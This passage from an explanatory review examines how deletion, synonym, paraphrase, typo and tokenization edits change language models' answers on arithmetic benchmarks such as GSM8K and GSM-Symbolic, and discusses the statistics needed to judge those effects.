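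Their own figures show that something else must have contributed. The most influential word in a prompt is judged either necessary or inert, so suppressing it should give the same result as one of those two settings. The model always takes the most probable token, so its answers don't vary randomly. Any question it gets wrong with the most influential word suppressed should therefore also be wrong in at least one of the two settings, and the error rate should be no higher than the sum of their rates. For Qwen-3.5-4B, those rates are 28.3% and 18.8%, which add up to 47.1%, but suppressing the most influential word produced errors on 55.8% of questions. For Gemma-3-12B, the two rates add up to 30.2%, and suppressing the most influential word produced errors on 32.1%.

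The settings must therefore have chosen from different sets of words. Jiang and colleagues mention a "numeric guard" in one comparison and exclude numbers from another, so probably only the most-influential-word setting could suppress numbers. In that case, much of the gap comes from a simple rule against suppressing numbers, and less of it from the model's judgment.

The random-word controls are more informative. Zeroing a word disturbs the network artificially and doesn't truly delete the word. If that disturbance alone made the model more accurate, suppressing a random word should have helped about as much. Doing so raised Qwen-3.5-4B's score by only 1.2 points and lowered Gemma-3-12B's by 2.3. But the problem may need the randomly chosen word, so a random word judged inert is a fairer comparison. Suppressing one gave Qwen-3.5-4B a score of 75.6%, which is 5.6 points lower than with the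 most influential inert word. The same judge classified both words as inert, so the wording of its prompt can't explain this difference. Choosing words by influence appears to find ones whose suppression helps Qwen-3.5-4B, at least on GSM8K.

Qwen-3.5-4B's accuracy also rose when another model judged the words in its place, to 82.7% with GPT-5.6 and 83.0% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Suppressing every word on a fixed list of function words, with no judge, gave 75.8%. Jiang and colleagues also repeated the comparison with random sampling on 300 questions. The fixed list averaged 77.5% and their method 79.6%, a difference that could be due to variation between runs. Both did better than the unmodified model, which averaged 74.1%.

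Another possible explanation is that suppression gives the model a second attempt. To find the most that suppression could achieve, Jiang and colleagues counted a question as solved if any of several attempts was right. Each attempt suppressed a different inert word, and they compared the results with the same number of ordinary random samples:

| Qwen-3.5-4B | Suppressed words | Ordinary samples |
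|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 5 attempts | 92.1% | 90.8% |
| GSM8K, 10 attempts | 92.4% | 93.9% |
| AQUA-RAT, 5 attempts | 90.2% | 87.8% |
| AQUA-RAT, 10 attempts | 90.9% | 92.1% |

With ten attempts, ordinary sampling did slightly better than suppression on both datasets for Qwen-3.5-4B. The model can evidently solve most of the problems it first gets wrong, so a correct answer after suppression doesn't prove that the suppressed word caused the original error. For Gemma-3-12B, suppression was still ahead at ten attempts, by 0.4 points on each dataset.

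Getting a second attempt doesn't explain the whole gain, because a second attempt can also spoil a correct answer. On the GSM8K questions where the method found a word to suppress, it corrected 13.5% of Qwen-3.5-4B's answers and spoiled 4.6%. Ordinary sampling without suppression raised average accuracy much less.

A more serious difficulty is that many of the suppressed words came from the instructions rather than the math problems. Jiang and colleagues left the four most frequent instruction words ("sentences", "at", "then" and "final") out of their word clouds of suppressed words, but others still appeared, including "concise" for Qwen-3.5-9B and "short" for Gemma-3-27B. The models were also limited to 350 tokens per response, and Gemma-3-12B reached that limit in a timing test.

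These details suggest that suppression may sometimes have weakened an instruction to keep the answer short. Writing out more steps often helps a model with arithmetic, so accuracy could rise even if no word in the problem had caused errors. The word "concise" has no role in the calculation, but it is supposed to affect the response. Repeating the test with suppression limited to words in the problem would show how much of the gain remains.

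The effect was also much smaller in the other models. Averaged over five benchmarks, the gain was 3.9 points for Qwen-3.5-4B and between 1.1 and 1.5 points for the other three. For Gemma-3-12B, the method found an inert word on only 15.9% of GSM8K questions, compared with 92.1% for Qwen-3.5-4B.

### Training a model to predict its own changes

Frontier models can also fail to predict how an edit will affect them. Zeng and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro a GSM8K question that both answered correctly with 623. After the researchers inserted a short misleading statement, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in all ten. When asked, both models predicted that the edit wouldn't change their answer. This is a single example chosen as an illustration. Across 18 models, the ability to make such predictions did not simply follow general ability, and some smaller models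 did better than stronger ones.

Models' explanations of their own behavior are still informative. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models predicted a model's behavior 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points more accurately after reading its explanations. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tests explanations more directly by asking a model to propose an edit that should change its own decision. Larger models succeeded more often. One style of prompt produced smaller edits that were more like those a person would choose, but these edits changed the model's decision less often. An explanation that looks sensible to a reader may therefore be a poor guide to what influenced the model.

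Training can improve these predictions. Before training, Qwen3-8B rarely predicted that removing a hint would change its answer. Li and colleagues trained it on the measured effects of such removals, then had it predict whether its answer to a new multiple-choice question would change and, if so, to what. It got both parts right 83.4% of the time, compared with 8.9% before training. Llama-3.1-8B, trained to make the same predictions about Qwen3-8B, reached 58.1%. Li and colleagues take the gap between the two trained models as evidence that a model has some access to its own workings that another model lacks.

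Zeng and colleagues didn't find this advantage consistently. They trained models from three families on a wide range of questions about their own behavior, and all three improved. In a comparison of Qwen3-8B with GPT-OSS-20B, models did predict themselves better. But a Qwen model could outperform a Llama model at predicting how often edits change the Llama model's own answers, so much of the skill may be general knowledge about how language models respond to edits.

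In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tested whether a trained model describes its own behavior or repeats what it learned from the training examples. They trained Qwen3-8B on the measured effects of removing hints and other cues, while penalizing changes in its ordinary answers. Its behavior still shifted a little, so some training examples no longer described it correctly. In these cases, the model's predictions matched its new behavior more often than its old. For hints in multiple-choice questions, they matched the new behavior 79% of the time. Without the penalty, the model's behavior changed more and its predictions matched the old behavior better.

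This is stronger evidence of self-knowledge than accuracy alone, because the model never saw examples of its new behavior. But a hint such as "Hint: A" is a much more obvious influence than an "and" in the middle of a sentence. Neither Li and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues tested incidental words in arithmetic problems. Zeng and colleagues advise users to check a model's reports about itself against its behavior, even after training.

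## How do paraphrase and synonym tests differ, and what do they find?

Deleting a word can damage the sentence around it, as when "hard-working" became "-working" in the GPT-5.2 test. Testers can avoid this by replacing words instead of removing them. If the meaning stays the same, any change from a right answer to a wrong one is an error. But a rewritten problem usually differs from the original in many words, so it is hard to tell which of them the model depended on.

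### Three ways to edit Emma's problem

The table shows three edits that all affect the word "buys".

| Edit | New text | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "She gives 6 to Ben, then twice as many as she gave away." | Unclear |
| Synonym | "She gives 6 to Ben, then purchases twice as many as she gave away." | 18 |
| Full paraphrase | "After giving Ben 6 of her 12 apples, Emma purchases double the number she gave him. What is her new total?" | 18 |

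Deletion isolates a single word, because the rest of the text stays the same. But it leaves a gap in the sentence, and a reader could think that Emma gave away another 12 apples, which she doesn't have. If the model's answer changes, the cause may be the loss of the meaning of "buys" or the broken sentence.

The paraphrase reads normally, but only seven of the original 25 words remain, and the 6 now comes before the 12. If the model gets this version wrong, the cause could be "purchases", "double", the order of the numbers or the new question. A tester can narrow down the cause by making the changes one at a time, as long as each version in between is still good English.

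Replacing one word with a synonym changes only one position in the text, keeping the sentence intact and the correct answer at 18. But any effect on the model could come from removing "buys" or from adding "purchases", which the model may have trouble with. Many of the words that matter most in arithmetic have no one-word synonym. "Twice as many" can become "two times as many", but "double as many" isn't standard English.

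Changing a name works in much the same way. "Emma" and "Priya" aren't synonyms, but the calculation doesn't depend on who owns the apples, so the answer should stay the same as long as the tester changes every mention.

### Synonym attacks and GSM-Plus

Synonym tests are older than today's large language models. *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) looks for replacement rules that keep the meaning of a text but change a model's output. In a typical synonym attack, a program tries many replacements and keeps one that makes the model fail. The attack counts as a success even if the model withstands 99 replacements and fails only on the hundredth. It therefore proves that a harmful synonym exists, but not that ordinary changes of wording often cause failures.

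GSM-Plus, which Qintong Li and colleagues released in 2024, applies eight types of change to GSM8K problems. Some versions only rephrase the problem or add an irrelevant sentence, while others change the numbers or operations and so need a new answer. An overall score on GSM-Plus combines all of these changes, so a low score doesn't show that rewording caused the errors.

### Changed names and number formats in small models

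Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, used edits close to a one-word swap. They made 677 pairs of original and edited problems from the GSM8K test set. In 341 pairs, the edit changes the characters' names. In the other 336, it changes only the format of the numbers, such as "5 dollars" for "$5" or "60 percent" for "60%". Three open-weight models answered both versions, always choosing the most probable token. The paper counts a flip only when the model gets the original right and the edited version wrong, which is narrower than the usual definition.

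| Model | Flips, all pairs | Flips, new names | Flips, new number formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 45.1% | 27.3% | 63.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 33.5% | 23.5% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% | 18.2% | 39.6% |

These rates are high for such small edits, but they count only answers that changed from right to wrong, so they can overstate the loss in accuracy. Suppose a model solves 70 of 100 original problems. After the edits, it gets 10 of those 70 wrong but solves 8 that it had missed before. The flip rate is 10%, but accuracy falls by only 2 points, from 70% to 68%.

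This can't explain Mistral's result for number formats. A flip only counts if the model answered the original correctly, so Mistral must have solved at least 63.1% of the originals and at most 36.9% of the edited versions. Its accuracy fell by at least 26 points when "$5" became "5 dollars".

That is a surprisingly large effect, and the minimum of 63.1% on the originals is also high for this model. Han and colleagues used version 0.2 of Mistral-7B-Instruct. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) reports 36% for version 0.1 and 52% for version 0.3 on 100 GSM8K problems. The problems and prompts differ, so the figures need not agree, but the 63.1% needs replication before anyone relies on it. A replication could check whether the software that reads the answers handles "$18" and "18 dollars" equally well.

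The flips for changed names are harder to attribute to the format of the answer. They suggest that these three models solve the problem but also respond to details irrelevant to it. Han and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and say the effect of scale is unknown.

### Rewording in stronger models

More capable models seem to do much better. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) started from 100 GSM8K problems and used a language model to write altered versions at up to five levels of severity. The seven families of edits range from paraphrases and typing errors to unanswerable questions. After automatic checks, 4,473 tests remained, including 573 paraphrases and 818 layout changes that keep every word.

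The main score, called stability, gives more weight to larger edits:

stability = Σ (*c* × *m*) / Σ *m*

For each test, *c* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and *m* is the share of characters in the text that the edit changed. A paraphrase that changes 40% of the text therefore counts four times as much as one that changes 10%.

| Model | Accuracy on originals | Stability, paraphrase | Stability, layout | Stability, irrelevant sentences |
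|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98.0% | 96.5% | 98.5% | 96.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3% | 91.7% | 94.6% | 94.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.3% | 86.7% | 81.2% | 68.3% |
| Phi4-mini | 72.3% | 68.5% | 73.2% | 72.9% |

Paraphrasing lowered each model's accuracy by 1.5 to 3.8 points. The test used only 100 underlying problems, so differences of this size are weak evidence of any effect. Even at the highest severity, every model kept at least 80% of its original accuracy on paraphrases and layout changes. The models were generally stable except for GPT-4o-mini, which lost 8 points when the layout changed and 21 when the text contained irrelevant sentences.

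Even Phi4-mini, a small open-weight model, lost little accuracy. This is consistent with the flips in the three models above, because some answers may have changed from right to wrong while about as many changed from wrong to right.

Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *GSM-SEM*, found a similarly small effect of paraphrasing in larger models. They tested 12 models in 14 settings, from Llama 3.1 405B to GPT-5.1, and ran every problem at least five times. Their comparison also separates paraphrasing from bigger changes:

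| Version of the problems | Average change in accuracy compared with GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | −1.17 points |
| GSM-Symbolic (new names and numbers) | −2.36 points |
| GSM8K-SEM (new story, same calculation) | −4.02 points |
| GSM-Plus (eight types of change) | −5.37 points |
| GSM-Symbolic with a new story | −8.28 points |
| GSM-Plus with a new story | −13.53 points |

Grok 3 scored about 1 point higher on the paraphrases than on the originals. The average loss of 1.17 points is also uncertain, because the same table lists a relative loss of 0.69%. A 1.17-point loss from about 95% would be a relative loss of about 1.2%, so the two figures apparently use different baselines.

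GSM-SEM goes beyond paraphrase with "new story" versions, which change the people, objects or events in a problem but keep its calculation and answer. For example, a problem about a spreading plague becomes one about a spreading rumor. In one method, a language model works backward from the answer to a new question, and in another, it keeps the numbers and changes the setting.

The drop for these versions partly reflects how Singh and colleagues selected them. Three other models, including GPT-4o, tried each candidate. If all three got it right or all three got it wrong, it stayed in the set only if its wording was moderately similar to the original's. Candidates on which the models disagreed were exempt from this test, so the selection favors problems that at least one model had failed. The size of the drop depends heavily on how strict the filter is. With the strictest setting, the average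 relative loss on the combined versions rose to about 28%.

Rewriting can also change the meaning by accident. In one example, Arjun goes to a store with $1,100, buys 4 packs of crackers at $0.25 and some pretzels at $1, and gets $11 in change, so he must have bought 1,088 pretzels. In the harder version, Priya "spent $1100" on baskets at the same two prices and ends up with 1% of her money as change. The answer is still 1,088 if she started with $1,100, but 1,099 if she spent that amount, as the text says. The test counts 1,099 as wrong, even though it follows from the literal wording. People checked every problem in the released sets and rated fewer than 3% of the generated ones as below standard, but this example shows that a reviewer can miss such a change in meaning.

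Rewording also sometimes improves models' answers. In one original problem, the solver must find Watson's April earnings without being told how many weeks to count. Models did better on a rewritten version that specifies four weeks. When a wrong answer becomes right after an edit, the original may have been unclear.

### The dispute over GSM-Symbolic

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) make the best-known claims about changed wording. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times to make 50 sets of 100 problems that need the same steps as the originals.

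Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models on sets of problems made by changing the names and numbers in published ones. Accuracy varied between the sets, by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Most models also did better on the published originals than on the new versions. Changing only the names had a modest effect, while changing the numbers lowered accuracy further. The researchers suggested that the originals had leaked into the training data, and that models copy reasoning steps from training instead of reasoning logically.

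Only changing the names preserves the problem's meaning. Changing the numbers, as in the numeric remapping test, requires a new answer, so a model can fail because the arithmetic is harder. The strongest models were hardly affected. GPT-4o scored 95.0% on the originals and 94.9% on the new versions, and o1-mini rose from 93.0% to 94.5%.

#### Are the drops larger than chance?

In *Towards more rigorous evaluations* (November 2024), Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov criticized Mirzadeh and colleagues for treating the original score as exact when comparing it with the 50 new scores. The original score comes from only 100 problems.

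Phi-3-mini scored 85.0% on the 100 original problems and averaged 80.7% on the 50 new sets, with a standard deviation of 2.94 points. The standard error of that average is 2.94/√50 = 0.42 points, so if the 85.0% is treated as exact, the drop of 4.3 points is about ten standard errors. But a score of 85% on 100 problems has its own standard error of about 3.6 points. With that included, the drop is only 1.2 standard errors, which could easily be chance.

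Mirzadeh and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper that extensive statistical testing would add little to its main point, but they conceded that their results would not be significant under their critics' assumptions.

Długosz and colleagues then retested 20 of the open-weight models. Their analysis allows for the fact that each new problem comes from the same template as an original, so an easy template tends to be easy in every version:

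log-odds of a correct answer = *a* + *b* × (1 if the problem is new, 0 if it is an original) + *u*

Here *u* is a separate adjustment for each template, and a negative *b* means the model does worse on new versions. The estimate was repeated on 2,000 random selections of the templates to measure its uncertainty.

The drop was significant for 8 of the 20 models when each was tested separately. Testing 20 models would produce about one such result by chance. After a correction for multiple tests, only Phi-2's drop was still significant, with accuracy falling from 60.0% to 39.7%.

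The other models may still have been affected. Nineteen of the 20 did worse on the new versions, and the average drop was 5.3 points. The models answered the same problems, so their results aren't independent, but this pattern would be surprising if the new versions were no harder. The data can't support a firm claim about most of the individual models.

Some of the original figures also look doubtful. Mirzadeh and colleagues reported that Gemma-7B fell from 50.0% to 25.6%, the largest drop in their table. In the new test, it scored 48.0% and 47.7%. The original table lists the same 25.6%, with the same standard deviation, for the instruction-tuned version of the model, so a copying error is likely.

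#### Larger numbers and different prompts

Although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the range of numbers similar, Długosz and colleagues also found that the new problems contain larger numbers than the originals. They measured this by adding the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers written as digits in each problem. Emma's problem scores log 12 + log 6 = 1.86, and a version with 120 and 60 apples would score 3.86. When they included this measure in the analysis, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

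Phi-2's results suggest that it had trouble with the arithmetic rather than the wording. Its accuracy fell by 20 points on the new versions when it did the calculations itself, but not when the researchers asked it to write a short program for each problem and had a computer run it. With the programs, accuracy was 63.0% on the originals and 66.6% on the new versions, so Phi-2 could evidently set up the new problems about as well as the old ones.

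The wording around a problem sometimes affected accuracy more than the problem's own names and numbers did. Each prompt began with eight worked examples. When Długosz and colleagues reworded the solutions in those examples and changed their layout, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on the original problems fell from 55.0% to 21.0%, and the model often gave no answer. By comparison, its accuracy had been less than 8 points lower on the new problems than on the originals. All the models in this retest have 27 billion parameters or fewer and date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current leading models.

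#### Adding one irrelevant clause

The 2024 paper tested models on GSM-NoOp, a set of problems with an added clause that sounds relevant but shouldn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

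| Model | Originals | New names and numbers | With an added clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-27B-it | 92.0% | 88.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

These drops are far too large for the statistical objections to explain, and Długosz and colleagues didn't test the added clauses. The main question is whether the clauses were irrelevant. People usually mention a detail because it matters, so a reader might assume that the small kiwis should be left out of the total.

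This defense is weaker for other examples. One problem asks what Liam should pay now for school supplies and adds that prices were 10% lower last year. He owes $291 at current prices, but o1-preview reduced every price by 10% and answered $261.90.

In 2026, an informal replication tested how much of the effect came from ambiguity. The original GSM-NoOp problems weren't available, so the testers had Claude Opus 4.6 write new clauses, which gave 945 usable problems. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each clause was truly irrelevant, and only 117 passed. On the full set, the drops were similar to those of 2024. On the 117 that passed, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost at most 2 points, and no loss was distinguishable from zero. The replication used the GPT-4o version current in 2024, so newer training can't explain that model's result.

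This is good evidence that ambiguity caused much of the drop, but the filter may also have removed distracting clauses that were unambiguous, and kept the ones that are easiest to dismiss. For example, it rejected a clause saying that the same bags held 8 kilograms each last season, which a careful reader would ignore, just as Liam should ignore last year's prices. A second model judged the clauses more leniently and kept 36% of them instead of 12%. The drops were still indistinguishable from zero, which reduces this concern.

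Golsefid's results are similar for the stronger models. Adding sentences that a language model had judged irrelevant barely lowered the scores of o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It lowered GPT-4o-mini's much more, so irrelevant text still distracts some models.

### Combining the two kinds of test

A model that always answered 18 to Emma's problem would pass every paraphrase and synonym test, because these edits keep the correct answer. To check whether a model follows the text, a tester also needs edits that change the correct answer. Those edits aren't enough alone, because a model that changed its answer after every edit would seem to respond to the needed words.

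In Golsefid's test, o4-mini handled paraphrases almost perfectly and usually noticed when a question left out essential information. But when a question rested on an impossible premise, o4-mini and the other two commercial models recognized the problem only 7% to 8% of the time. They usually did the arithmetic and gave a number. Phi4-mini, the weakest at ordinary problems, recognized impossible premises 47% of the time.

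Deletion and synonym replacement are also more informative when a tester applies both to the same word. For "buys" in Emma's problem, there are four possible results for a model that first answered 18:

| "buys" deleted | "buys" replaced by "purchases" | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changes, or the model points out the gap | Still 18 | The model depends on the word's meaning, or on having a verb there, but not on the exact word |
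| Answer changes, or the model points out the gap | Answer changes | The model depends on the exact word, or any edit at this point disturbs it |
| Still 18 | Still 18 | The model inferred the purchase, remembered the problem or used a shortcut |
| Still 18 | Answer changes | The new word caused the error |

Deletion alone can't distinguish the first row from the second, and replacement alone can't distinguish the first from the third. None of the rewording studies above deleted and replaced the same words, so they don't show how often each pattern occurs. Combining the two tests takes few runs for a short problem. If the model always picks the most probable token, the 25 words in Emma's problem need at most 51 runs, one for the original and two for each word. Words such as "twice" that have no suitable synonym need only the deletion run.

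## Could the edit itself cause the change?

When Clarke and colleagues deleted "hard" from "hard-working", they removed the word's meaning from GPT-5.2's input, but they also left the odd fragment "-working" and shifted the position of every later token. Either of these side effects could affect an answer, and some answers change by chance. A tester has to rule out these other explanations before attributing a changed answer to the missing word's meaning.

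### Text unlike the training data

Neural networks work best on inputs that resemble their training data. Deleting "6" from Emma's problem leaves "She gives to Ben", and a model may do badly on that partly because it has seen few such sentences.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) showed how large this effect might be in image recognition. A network correctly classified 76.7% of photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection. Replacing a random 90% of each photograph with its average color reduced accuracy to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way scored 63.5%. The remaining tenth was evidently enough to recognize most photographs, so missing information can't fully explain the drop to 0.5%.

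They turned this into a method called remove-and-retrain. It removes the pixels that an explanation method ranks highest, trains new networks on the damaged images, and checks whether accuracy falls further than it does after removing random pixels. Several popular explanation methods did no better than picking pixels at random.

Retraining has its own problems. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network isn't the one that produced the explanation. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, add that retraining takes a lot of computation and can leak the correct answer. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) shows that the shape of the removed area alone can reveal what an image contained. Similarly, if a tester deleted "twice" from every training problem that contained it and kept the old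 answers, the retrained model could learn to double whenever it read "as many as".

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that if a trained model's output changes after an edit, the edit certainly caused the change, but they worry about how people interpret the result. Suppose a classifier learns to rate single words as positive or negative, and a tester replaces a word with a mask symbol. The symbol wasn't in the training data for this task, so the classifier's output for it depends largely on the random starting weights and training settings. The word's score compares the output for the word with the output for the symbol, so it also depends on those weights and settings, although people expect it to show what the model learned about the word.

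Their remedy is to include texts with missing words in the original training. This made their classifiers up to 22.9 points more accurate on such texts, but an average of 0.7 points less accurate on complete ones. Madsen and colleagues use a similar remedy. However, a tester can't retrain a commercial chatbot, and retraining an open-weight model changes the model under test.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how unusual edited texts are for a model that predicts the next token, as chatbots do. They removed 10% to 50% of the tokens from film-review sentences, using three ways of choosing which tokens to remove. They called an edited sentence abnormal if Gemma-2b-instruct, a small open-weight model, assigned it a lower probability than 99% of the original sentences.

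| Way of removing tokens | Abnormal texts |
|---|---|
| Deletion | 20–81% |
| Mask symbol or "unknown" symbol | 93–100% |
| Blocking attention | 63–81% |
| Fluent replacement written by another model | 1–11% |

Hase and colleagues found that mask symbols and blocked attention did the least damage, but they tested BERT and RoBERTa, which are trained to fill in masked words. A placeholder that is common in those models' training can be very unusual input for a chatbot. Removing one of the 25 words in the Emma problem is a much smaller change than removing 10% to 50% of a sentence, so a leave-one-out test should produce fewer abnormal texts. Fluent replacements avoid most of this problem, but they add new information, and in this study the second model wrote them specifically to change the classifier's answer.

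### The same letters in different tokens

An edit can also change the tokens next to it. Many models have one token for "has" after a space and another for "has" at the start of a text. If a tester deletes "Emma" from "Emma has 12 apples", the model may receive a different token for "has".

Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026), in *Say Anything but This*, found that models sometimes mix up such tokens in a simple editing task. In more than 11,000 trials, they told open-weight models to replace marked words in news articles. Some outputs contained the original word spelled with different tokens, which the researchers call a "phantom edit". In Gemma3-4B, 72% of these swapped one whole-word token for another, often a version with a leading space for one without. The researchers think the models mistook the new tokens for a new word. However, a model that failed to follow the instruction and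 copied the word could produce the same output. The researchers didn't test arithmetic, but they suggest that future work change a problem's tokens while keeping its text the same.

Earlier tests suggest that unusual tokenization usually has little effect on a model's performance. Zheng, Liu and Ahia (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, split the text of 20 benchmarks into tokens at random. Instruction-tuned models kept up to 93.4% of their normal performance, and up to 90.8% when every character was a separate token. This robustness may vary by language, as *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) reports. One changed token after a deletion is a much smaller disturbance, so it should rarely matter in an English problem.

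An edit that changes how a long number splits into groups of digits could make the calculation easier or harder without changing the problem. Zheng and colleagues improved performance on large-number arithmetic by 33% by grouping digits from the right, so that 1234567 becomes 1, 234 and 567 instead of 123, 456 and 7.

### Typing errors and broken words

Typing errors have a stronger effect on tokens, because they can break a familiar word into rare pieces. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this fragmentation in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*. They changed about 10% of the words in each problem by replacing a letter with one next to it on the keyboard or by swapping two adjacent letters. As a control, they added fillers such as "um" and "you know", which lengthen the text but leave the other words whole. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K.

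| Model | Original | Neighboring key | Swapped letters | Fillers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.4% | 72.9% | 58.6% | 80.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.8% | 51.8% | 42.0% | 70.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 39.7% | 27.6% | 20.1% | 37.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.5% | 70.6% | 56.9% | 84.0% |

Fillers changed accuracy by less than 2 points, so the extra length doesn't explain the losses. The researchers then analyzed 4,160 examples from GSM8K and three other benchmarks that these four models had answered correctly before the typing errors. Of the four measures they compared, fragmentation was the strongest predictor of a right answer turning wrong. An increase of one standard deviation in fragmentation multiplied the odds by 1.93, or by 2.84 after they controlled for the change in the number of tokens.

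This doesn't prove that fragmentation caused the errors. The 4,160 examples include texts with typos in 5% to 30% of the words. A text with more typos is more fragmented, but it is also harder to read in other ways.

A more controlled comparison gave weaker results. On 500 GSM8K problems, Llama-3.1-8B scored 69.4% on the originals, 66.2% with neutral padding and 64.2% with keyboard errors that added the same number of tokens as the padding. The gap between padding and keyboard errors is ten problems, which could easily be chance. Swapping letters fragmented the text just as much as keyboard errors did, but the model scored 68.2%, higher than with padding. These losses are much smaller than those in the table for the same model and stated error rate, so this comparison can't explain the main results.

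The type of fragment also seems to matter. Zhu and colleagues tested the larger Llama-3.3-70B on 100 GSM8K problems with errors that imitate badly scanned text. These errors fragmented the words more than swapped letters did, but accuracy fell less. It was 95% on the original problems, 91% to 93% with scanning errors, and 79% with swapped letters. The researchers suggest that scanning errors produce more familiar fragments.

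Where an error falls may matter more than how much it fragments the text. In GSM8K problems with swapped characters, 77% of right answers turned wrong when the swap hit a number, compared with 33% when it didn't. But swapping the digits of 48 gives 84, which changes the correct answer, so some of these apparent failures may be correct answers to the new problem. This could also account for part of GPT-5.4's drop in accuracy on 100 problems, from 97% to 82% without reasoning and from 96% to 73% with it.

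In another test, the researchers added irrelevant sentences to the problems and put typing errors either in those sentences or in the part the solution needs. Errors in the irrelevant sentences lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points, compared with 21 points for errors in the needed part. Deleting a word should cause even less fragmentation than a typing error, because it usually leaves the surrounding words whole, unless the tester deletes only part of a word.

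### Words that change position

Deleting a word also moves the words after it. Whether this matters depends on how the model represents positions. Some older models learned a separate code for each position in the text, so they represent a word at position 12 slightly differently from the same word at position 11. Most current open-weight models instead use the distance between tokens.

*Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) shows that moving a text to later positions can change the label a text classifier gives it. Software often adds empty padding to short texts to process several texts together, and padding on the left pushes the real words to later positions. Classifiers with learned position codes changed their label in 20.1% of comparisons, even though the text was identical. The rate was 10.3% among classifiers that met an accuracy threshold. Models that use only the distance between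 tokens never changed their label in 29,463 comparisons.

*The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings* (2022) found that language models with learned position codes did worse when all the positions shifted by the same amount. By contrast, in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025), shifting every position didn't affect how Llama 3 continued "The capital of France is", but stretching the distances between words did.

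Deleting a problem's first word shifts all the other words equally. Deleting a word in the middle also brings the words before and after the gap one token closer together, which the shift tests don't cover. The filler results suggest that such small changes in distance usually have little effect. But *perturber* (Tran, 2026), a tool for making small edits to text, describes adding quotation marks, spaces or line breaks around a text as the most disruptive kind of edit. Tran gives no figures for this, and the added marks could have an effect of their own.

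### Differences that arise by chance

A model that draws its tokens at random can give different answers to the same text. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, therefore warn against comparing a single answer from before an edit with a single answer from after it.

Suppose a model is right in 95 of 100 runs of a problem, but in only 60 of 100 after a word is deleted. The difference is 35 percentage points, with a standard error of

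√(0.95 × 0.05/100 + 0.60 × 0.40/100) ≈ 0.054

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 10.5 points, on either side of the measured 35-point fall. The true fall could plausibly be between 24.5 and 45.5 points and is very unlikely to be zero. With 20 runs of each version and the same percentages, the margin would be about 23.5 points.

Rauba and colleagues use a permutation test, which doesn't assume a particular statistical distribution:

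1. Run both versions the same number of times and pool the answers.
2. Divide the pool at random into two equal groups and measure how much they differ.
3. Repeat this many times, and count how often the random groups differ at least as much as the real ones.

If *c* of *B* random divisions produce a difference at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is (1 + *c*)/(1 + *B*). A small p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference. The test can compare the meanings of whole responses, but for arithmetic it is simpler to compare the share of correct answers.

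#### Why one greedy run is not enough

A greedy run, in which the model always takes the most probable token, doesn't show how close the model came to a different answer. Suppose a model would be right in 55% of sampled runs on the original problem and 45% on the edited one. Its greedy answer could change from right to wrong even though its accuracy fell by only 10 points. Reliably detecting a difference that small takes about 400 sampled runs of each version.

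Even greedy runs aren't perfectly repeatable. A server may round numbers slightly differently depending on which other requests it is processing. That can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and the rest of the solution may then differ.

#### Comparing the same problems before and after

A tester often makes the same kind of edit to many problems and runs each version once. A paired test works best here because it compares each problem with its own edited version, which removes the variation in difficulty between problems.

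Suppose a model solves 70 of 100 problems before the edit and 58 after it. Fifteen answers changed from right to wrong and three from wrong to right. McNemar's test uses only these 18 problems. If the edit made no difference on average, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

(15 − 3)² / (15 + 3) = 8.0

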